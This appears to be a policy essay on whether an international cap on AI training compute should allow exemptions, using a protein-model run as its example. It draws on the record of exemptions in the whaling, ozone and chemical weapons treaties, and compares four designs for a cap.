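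Tests are better at finding an ability than at proving its absence. Even when inspectors have a model, re-running the computation matters because they need to know it is the one the company trained. The draft agreement allows the technical body to pause a run if monitoring reveals worrying abilities. With frequent tests of checkpoints, the body could therefore pause a run well before day 88, whereas monitors of a peaceful explosion could only report what had already happened.

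### Which checks exist and which are proposals

The table shows what each check would reveal and how ready each one is. The readiness judgements draw on work by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Check | What the company would have to expose | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Review of code and data | Training code and unpublished sequences | Separate tools exist, but none reliably detects deliberate disguise |
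| Approved techniques | Enough code to identify the methods | Needs an agreed list and skilled reviewers, but no new technology |
| Inspectors on site | The site's layout, equipment and working practices | Ready for counting and watching chips; devices that copy data are a proposal |
| Re-running samples | Code, data and parameters for each sampled interval | Limited experiments; needs a data centre that both sides trust |
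| Tests of the model | Access to the model, though special hardware could hide its parameters | Confidential tests have reached the pilot stage; no test can rule out every ability |

The secrets are valuable because a copy of the parameters is a copy of the finished product. Under the draft agreement, inspectors couldn't remove data or storage devices from the site, and the technical body would have to log access and prevent copying. But that body would also have to share all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, with the United States and China. A company in a third country could reasonably worry that its records would help competitors in both countries.

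Several methods could reduce this risk. One is Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips that lets two parties load encrypted material and run only a program both have approved. The company could load its model, the inspectors could load their tests, and the program would output only a pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to test AI systems confidentially. This shows that the basic procedure works between cooperating organisations. But Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break existing versions, so the pilot is weak evidence that the procedure would work in a dispute between governments.

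There is also a working prototype for recording training runs, described in *AIBoMGen* (2026). An engineer submits a model, a dataset and training settings to a platform, which runs the training and produces a signed record. The record includes hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, so a verifier can check that the files are the ones the platform recorded. The prototype handles classification and regression with images and tables of data, which is very different from training a protein model on 1,000 chips. It can show that nobody has replaced a dataset, but a signed file labelled "proteins" may still contain something else.

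*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware that would come closer to what an exemption needs. It could report how much compute and data a run used, how many parameters the model had, which tests the developer ran, and whether the training data included particular types. It would reveal nothing about data centres without the hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on related mechanisms inside chips and expected those mechanisms to take another two to five years.

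Governments could therefore start with inspectors, code review and confidential reporting, but would have to develop the stronger technical checks before using them. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about monitored data centres in general. They expect inspectors to be able to prevent violations there, because inspectors can cut the power if nothing else gives them confidence. Cutting the power works for a cap, but it doesn't help with an exemption, which is meant to let the run go ahead. If inspectors shut down every project they couldn't verify, the exemption would have little practical value.

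### Where a protein model differs from a nuclear charge

The argument against peaceful nuclear explosions concerned the device itself, what its owner learned by firing it, and what outsiders could inspect. These concerns apply to AI to different degrees.

A nuclear explosive built for civil use could destroy a city, whereas a protein model can't do the work of a general AI system, though it may pose biological dangers. Protein models are trained on the same chips as language models, with many of the same methods. In an exempt AI training run, the forbidden capability therefore lies mainly in the equipment and its users' knowledge, rather than in the trained model.

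Inspectors also have far more to examine with a training run, because the code, data and parameters survive it, while an explosion destroys the charge. They can test these files repeatedly, and can use software to examine them without showing them to a person. But anyone who steals the files has the finished product, whereas an observer who glimpsed the inside of a warhead would still have had to build one.

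If inspection worked well enough, inspectors could establish that an AI company had trained a protein model, as it claimed. It would still be unclear how much that training run would help someone build general AI.

### Whether narrow models learn general skills

Two recent experiments tested whether models trained on other kinds of data acquire in-context learning, which researchers first studied in language models. This is the ability to work out a rule from examples in the input, without any change to the parameters. For example, a user might give a model several words with their letters reversed, and the model would then reverse a new word.

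Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, compared Evo 2, the DNA model whose training would have exceeded the 10²⁴ cap, with the Qwen3 family of language models. They wrote 100 rules for changing strings of eight zeros and ones, such as reversing the string or swapping its halves. They replaced the zeros and ones with letters of DNA for Evo 2 and with digits for Qwen3. Both improved steadily each time they multiplied the number of examples. The DNA model was better at copying and local changes, while the language models were better at rules that depend on one position or on a summary of the whole string.

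After a single example, however, Evo 2 did much worse than a program that always guessed the most common answer, and it became useful only after many examples. This suggests a real but limited ability, which nobody would notice in ordinary use of a DNA model.

In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of test on eight types of data. To check that the models were learning the rules, the researchers also gave them examples with shuffled answers, running 128 trials for each rule under each condition. Models of language, DNA, proteins, images, time series and integer sequences did better with correct answers than with shuffled ones. The same rules tended to benefit most in all of these models except the image model. The chess model did no better with correct answers, and the music model did only slightly better, after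 many examples.

The protein result matters most for the declared run, because it means inspectors can't infer from narrow data that a model has only narrow skills. But changing strings of eight symbols is very different from planning, programming or persuading people. Neither experiment showed a biology model doing any of those, so both are weak evidence that an exempt protein run would produce dangerous general abilities.

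More worryingly, the company could use the protein model as a starting point for training a language model. Breslow, Han and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which researchers first trained a model on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The model then reached a given level of accuracy on language up to 1.6 times faster than one that began with language.

If training on proteins gave the same advantage at this scale, which is unknown, 10²⁴ FLOP of language training after the protein run would match up to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from scratch. Ordinary progress in training methods would yield the same gain in about five months, at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite. If regulators also applied the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training to exempt models, that training would match at most 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP from scratch, well below the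 cap.

A direct test of the spillover from protein training to language ability would be fairly simple in principle. Researchers could train a large protein model on text and compare it with a model of the same design trained only on text. The difference in the compute each needed on text to reach the same ability would measure the spillover. Regulators could use the result to decide how much further training to allow.

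### Methods, teams and chips

General training methods could spread further than the abilities of the model they were developed for. An engineer who finds a better way to update parameters or keep chips busy during a protein run could immediately use it to train a language model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2. Its inventors introduced it mainly for machine translation, which was then a narrow application. A discovery of that size would let a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP match a run of 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that used older methods.

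Verifying the purpose of a run wouldn't prevent this, because the translation researchers had no need to hide their purpose. The list of approved techniques would help more, by stopping the company from trying new methods at large scale. But it would also make exempt research less useful, and ideas tested in smaller runs could still spread.

An exemption would also keep skilled teams together. The protein run would teach them something about running 1,000 chips for three months, but many companies already knew how to do this before any cap existed, so the run would mainly maintain their skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at leading AI companies and that a much smaller group is essential to the most advanced work.

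Keeping such people employed isn't obviously harmful. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to give Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work, partly so they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. A treaty that put thousands of AI researchers out of work might create the same danger. Protein research could give some of them a reason to stay within the law, though it would also preserve knowledge they could later use for a forbidden project.

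The chips may be easier to control. A government that expelled the inspectors would already have 1,000 chips connected for training, and could use them to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 29 days. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take almost ten months and one of 10²⁶ about eight years. Other governments would therefore have considerable time to respond if it tried to train a much larger model on one exempt cluster of this size.

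A hundred such clusters would be far more dangerous. If engineers could connect them efficiently, the clusters could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, even if every earlier run had really trained a protein model. A limit on the total number of chips at a country's exempt sites would address this danger, and inspectors could enforce it by counting chips, without determining what any of them had trained.

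## How exemptions in other treaties held or became loopholes

No observer ever attended a peaceful explosion under the 1976 rules, so nobody knows how well the rules would have worked. The exemptions in some other treaties are more informative because governments have used them for decades. The whaling convention exempts scientific research, the ozone treaty exempts critical uses of a pesticide, and the chemical weapons treaty allows small amounts of poison for medicine and a few other purposes.

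### Whaling for research

The members of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling meet as the International Whaling Commission, which adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. But Article VIII of the convention lets any government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it "thinks fit". Whaling under such a permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. The government must report the permit, and a scientific committee reviews the plan beforehand but can only comment on it.

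Japan lodged a formal objection, which exempted it from the moratorium. It withdrew the objection after the United States threatened to bar Japanese boats from American fishing grounds, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. It then began a research programme in the Antarctic, under which its whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 Japan replaced this programme with a larger one, JARPA II, under which it planned to kill 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. The convention allows the sale of meat from research whales, and the sales helped to pay for the research.

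Japan killed 17,637 whales under research permits between 1987 and 2019, about two-thirds of them in the Antarctic, according to a sum of the catches listed in the International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches*. Iceland used the same exemption to kill an average of 90 whales a year from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a campaign report.

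#### The court's test

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, in May 2010. Japan argued that whaling under Article VIII was wholly outside the convention and that the court had no power to judge the character of its permits, according to the American Society of International Law's *Australia v. Japan*. It also said the species it hunted were not endangered and the moratorium had no scientific basis. Japan said it killed no more whales than it considered necessary for its research, and that other methods could not always supply the data.

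The International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) sets out a two-part test. The judges asked whether the whaling programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and its use of killing were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They declined to define scientific research, to judge whether the aims were worthwhile, or to consider what individual officials might have wanted. A government could have other motives, such as keeping a whaling fleet at work, but the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

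The judges found that JARPA II met the first part of the test but not the second. They accepted that its activities were broadly scientific and that researchers could not get some of the data without killing whales. But Japan could not adequately explain why JARPA II needed about twice as many minke whales as the previous programme, which had much the same aims. The judges also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by making more use of non-lethal methods. The whalers fell far short of their targets, killing 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven seasons, and 103 minke whales instead of 850 in 2012–13, yet Japan said that it could still get meaningful results. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers from them, neither on its stated aims.

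The court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and it ordered Japan to revoke them. It also found, by thirteen to three, that Japan had followed the convention's procedure for submitting its plans. The procedure had therefore not stopped a programme that broke the moratorium.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* objected that the court should have applied the criteria in the convention and its guidelines instead of an "undefined standard of review". Yusuf has a point, because Article VIII does not say that the number of whales must be reasonable. The drafters of a new treaty could avoid this objection by writing the test into the text.

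#### What Japan did next

Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. But the court had banned further permits only for JARPA II, and Japan returned the next season under new research permits. It killed between 333 and 335 minke whales in each of the four seasons starting in 2015–16. That was far below the old target of 850, but more than it had caught in any of the four seasons before the judgment.

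In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the International Whaling Commission and hunt commercially in its own waters. It stopped whaling in the Antarctic, and its reported catch fell by about half, from 640 whales under the research exemption in 2018 and the following Antarctic season to 307 in its commercial hunt in 2020.

The moratorium greatly reduced whaling overall, and Japan's research catch was always well below its earlier commercial catch. But the exemption let Japan keep a fleet in the Antarctic and sell the meat for more than 30 years. Members who objected could do little about it until a court ruled in the 27th year.

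### Methyl bromide and the ozone layer

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests before planting. It also damages the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. A country whose growers still had no workable substitute could apply for a critical-use exemption.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) describes how governments request critical-use exemptions. A government states how many tonnes of methyl bromide it wants, for which crop and in which year. It has to show that growers have no technically and economically feasible alternative and that existing stocks can't meet the need. A committee of experts can recommend the full amount, recommend less, or say that it can't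 assess the request without more information. All the treaty's members then decide together. Permission usually covers one year, and the government must afterwards account for what its growers used.

The table gives the amounts in tonnes. Developing countries could apply from 2015, which explains the increase that year.

| Year of use | Requested | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 |
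| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
| 2018 | 299 | 245 |
| 2022 | 44 | 44 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

Approved use of methyl bromide fell by 99.98 per cent in 20 years. The last applicant, Canada, wanted the gas for one strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, where the provincial government had not accepted the other fumigants because it was concerned about groundwater.

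The exemption's first year was less impressive. The members approved 86 per cent of what governments requested for 2005, and the United States received 9,553 tonnes, well over half the total. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the whole exemption, although governments were supposed to draw on stocks before asking for new gas. The panel notes that private owners may not make their stocks available for critical uses, which partly answers this criticism. But an exemption that large in the first year of a ban looks more like a postponement. Yearly renewal could also become routine. Canada's allowance stayed at about 5 tonnes from 2015 to 2022 before it began to fall.

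The figures also leave out some gas, because only countries that apply for exemptions have to report their stocks. The panel thinks that other countries may hold about 1,000 tonnes for uses that the treaty restricts, so some growers may still be using the gas after they stopped applying for exemptions.

#### The exemption without a limit

The same treaty also exempts from its limits methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment, which means treating goods so that they don't carry pests abroad. No committee reviews the need for this use, and the amount has no ceiling. Thirty-nine countries used about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). That was about 2,000 times the amount approved for critical uses that year.

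Sri Lanka first reported consuming 34 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2024, weighted by the damage the gas does to ozone, when its limit was zero. It then corrected its report and confirmed that the gas had been for quarantine and pre-shipment, which are exempt uses, and this brought it back into compliance. Nothing suggests that the correction was false, but a country that wanted to hide ordinary farm use could make the same claim.

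The contrast between the two exemptions is the most useful evidence in this part of the record because both involve the same chemical, treaty and governments. The comparison is imperfect, since quarantine officers may have fewer substitutes than strawberry growers and a pest that reaches a new continent can do great harm. Reviewers applying a strict test would probably still approve some of the 8,000 tonnes, but none has been in a position to find out how much.

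### Small amounts of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and lists the most dangerous agents, including sarin and mustard gas, in its Schedule 1. A total ban on these chemicals would have stopped some legitimate work. Doctors have used a nitrogen mustard on the list to treat cancer, and soldiers need small samples of nerve agents to test gas masks and antidotes.

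The treaty, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, allows a state to have Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The types and quantities must be "strictly limited to those which can be justified" for these purposes. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne a year. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* explains that a state may transfer the chemicals only to another member and only for the same purposes, and that the recipient may not pass them on.

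The treaty also limits where states can make these chemicals. Most production has to take place in a "single small-scale facility", according to the definitions published by NACWC, the Indian authority for the treaty. The state must declare this facility and let international inspectors visit it. A large undeclared stock of sarin is illegal whatever its purpose, so an inspector who finds one does not have to establish what it was for.

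No government is publicly known to have built an arsenal from its permitted tonne. This is moderately good evidence that the exemption works, although much of what states declare is confidential. The ceiling is low compared with the arsenals the treaty was meant to eliminate. Russia alone declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. A state that used its whole allowance would have far too little for a long war.

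But a tonne is far more than an assassin needs. In 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied it. Nobody has shown publicly that the poison came from a permitted stock, and the treaty forbade the attack whatever the source. Still, any national ceiling high enough to allow research would also allow enough for an assassination. Members did not add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until 2019.

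The convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, mainly so that police can use tear gas, but it sets no such ceiling for this purpose and does not define law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a gas. The gas, which was related to the anaesthetic fentanyl, killed more than 100 hostages. Governments argued for years over whether the exemption covered such chemicals. In 2021 a majority of those voting decided that spraying them as an aerosol was not consistent with law enforcement.

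### Five differences between the exemptions

The table compares the rules. It lists the two methyl bromide exemptions separately because they worked so differently.

| Feature | Research whaling | Methyl bromide, critical uses | Methyl bromide, quarantine | Schedule 1 chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The whaling government | All members, after expert review | The government using it | Each government, within treaty limits |
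| Limit on the total | None | A tonnage for each country and year | None | One tonne for each state |
| Does permission expire? | Permits do, but programmes could continue indefinitely | Usually after one year | No | No |
| Who must prove the case | In practice, those who object | The applicant | Nobody in advance | The state must be able to justify its types and quantities |
| What outsiders see | Plans, catches and results | Applications and yearly accounts | Yearly tonnages | Declared facilities, through inspection |

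A limit on the total best separates the exemptions that held from those that stayed large. The exemptions for critical uses of methyl bromide and for Schedule 1 chemicals had one, while those for research whaling and quarantine fumigation did not. Expiry seems less important, because permission to hold a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals never expires. Openness alone did not prevent abuse. Japan published its whaling plans and reported its catches, but other governments couldn't stop the whaling.

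Three treaties are too few to establish a rule, and other differences may also explain their records. Growers found substitutes for methyl bromide, including steam, grafted plants and growing without soil. Few governments have wanted a tonne of nerve agent since 1997, whereas Japan wanted a whaling fleet. An exemption is easy to enforce when hardly anyone wants to abuse it, but AI companies would have much stronger reasons to exceed a training cap.

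A limit on total methyl bromide emissions also limits damage to the ozone layer, because each tonne does the same damage whoever releases it. A limit on total AI training may not prevent harm, because a single run might produce the system a cap exists to prevent, even in a year when the total was small. Whalers and strawberry growers also could not use their exemptions to learn how to make something forbidden, whereas India used one to learn how to make a nuclear explosive in 1974.

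The carve-out clause drafted by Scher and colleagues resembles the methyl bromide exemption in some respects and the whaling exemption in others. An international body would decide on exemptions, as it does for critical uses of methyl bromide. But the clause is closer to the whaling exemption in that it sets no limit on the total, has no expiry date, and does not specify who must prove that a run is safe.

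### Four designs for a training cap

Nobody has tried any of the four designs below, and the judgements about how each would fail are inferred from the treaty records, not from research on AI. Each design is applied to the same example, in which the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and a company wants to train a protein model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips.

#### No exemptions

Under a flat cap with no exemptions, the protein company could use only a third of the computation it wanted. Its model would probably be worse, though nobody can predict how many useful drugs or vaccines would be lost as a result. The cap would stop few other scientific runs at first, but it would stop more if regulators lowered it.

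If this design failed, the most likely reason would be that a government that valued such work refused to join or later left. Japan's departure from the whaling commission is an ambiguous warning. Japan left despite having an exemption for three decades, which suggests that exemptions do not guarantee that a country will stay. It then caught fewer whales, whereas a country that left an AI treaty would be free to train much larger models. Drafters could offer reluctant governments a promise to reconsider exemptions later, as Article VIII of the CTBT does, without allowing any in the meantime.

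#### A higher cap for everyone

Governments could instead raise the cap to 10²⁵ without asking what any training run is for, much as civil explosions and weapon tests had the same size limit in 1976. The protein company could go ahead without applying for an exemption or persuading anyone that its model was for biology. This design is the least burdensome for legitimate users whose runs fit under the higher limit.

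It would also allow everyone else the most training. A company could train a general model with more than three times the computation of the protein run without breaking a rule. The most likely failure is that the limit would stay fixed while training methods improved. If they improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10²⁵ after two years would match one of 9 × 10²⁵ at the start. Regulators could lower the limit, but by then every developer working near it, including the scientific ones, would have a reason to oppose them.

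#### Permits within a fixed total

A third possibility is to copy the critical-use procedure for methyl bromide. Members would keep the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP and set a yearly total for exempt training, for example 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for four protein runs of this size. Experts would review each application, the members would decide, and unused permission would lapse. Each exempt run would also need its own limit, because otherwise one applicant could use the whole total to train a single model with 12 times the compute the cap allows.

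The whaling judgment suggests that reviewers should ask whether the stated aim alone justifies 3 × 10²⁴ operations, whether the company has tried smaller runs, and what its earlier permits have produced. They would not have to decide whether protein research is worthwhile or determine the directors' private motives. An applicant that asked for three times as much computation as its last project, with much the same aims, would have to explain why. This test would reveal requests for more computation than the research needed, but a company could still plan an honest project of a reasonable size and use what it learned for general AI.

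The total would probably start too high, because the governments voting on it would include those whose companies wanted permits, and they could trade approvals. The members of the Montreal Protocol granted most of what applicants asked for in the first year. That mattered less for ozone than it might for AI, because the damage from one year was limited and the members could reduce the tonnage over the following decade, whereas a dangerous model trained in the first year would still exist a decade later.

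Legitimate users would be burdened mainly by delay and disclosure. Canada applied in early 2024 for gas to use in 2025. If an AI permit also took a year, and training methods for protein models improved as fast as the general estimate implies, the company could by then achieve the same result with 10²⁴ FLOP and would no longer need the permit. For the permit to be useful, reviewers would therefore have to decide within weeks or a few months, which would leave them less time to detect a false application.

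#### A single joint site

The last design would allow runs above the cap only at a data centre that the members operated together. The protein company would send its code and data, and the site's staff would run the program. Any run above 10²⁴ anywhere else would be illegal whatever its purpose, much as the chemical weapons treaty bans stocks of sarin above its limits. The precedent is only partial, because under that treaty each state runs its own facility and international inspectors visit it.

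This design would make the total easier to limit. A site with 1,000 chips, at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed for the protein run, could carry out about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations a year. Inspectors could hold members to that amount by counting chips. The staff could also confirm first-hand which program they had run, although they would still have to judge whether it qualified.

The most likely failure is that the site would never open, just as the explosion service promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty never operated. Members would have to agree on a host country, on who could hire the staff and on whose projects went first. If they agreed, the host could seize the site, which is less likely but more dangerous. The other members would have months to react if the site had only 1,000 chips, but far less time if it were much larger.

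This would be the most intrusive of the designs that let the protein company's run go ahead. The company would have to trust the site's staff with its unpublished sequences and the finished parameters, unless the hardware could keep them secret. It would also have to queue, because at 88 days a run the site could complete only four such projects a year. A fifth applicant would have to wait until the following year or train a smaller model.
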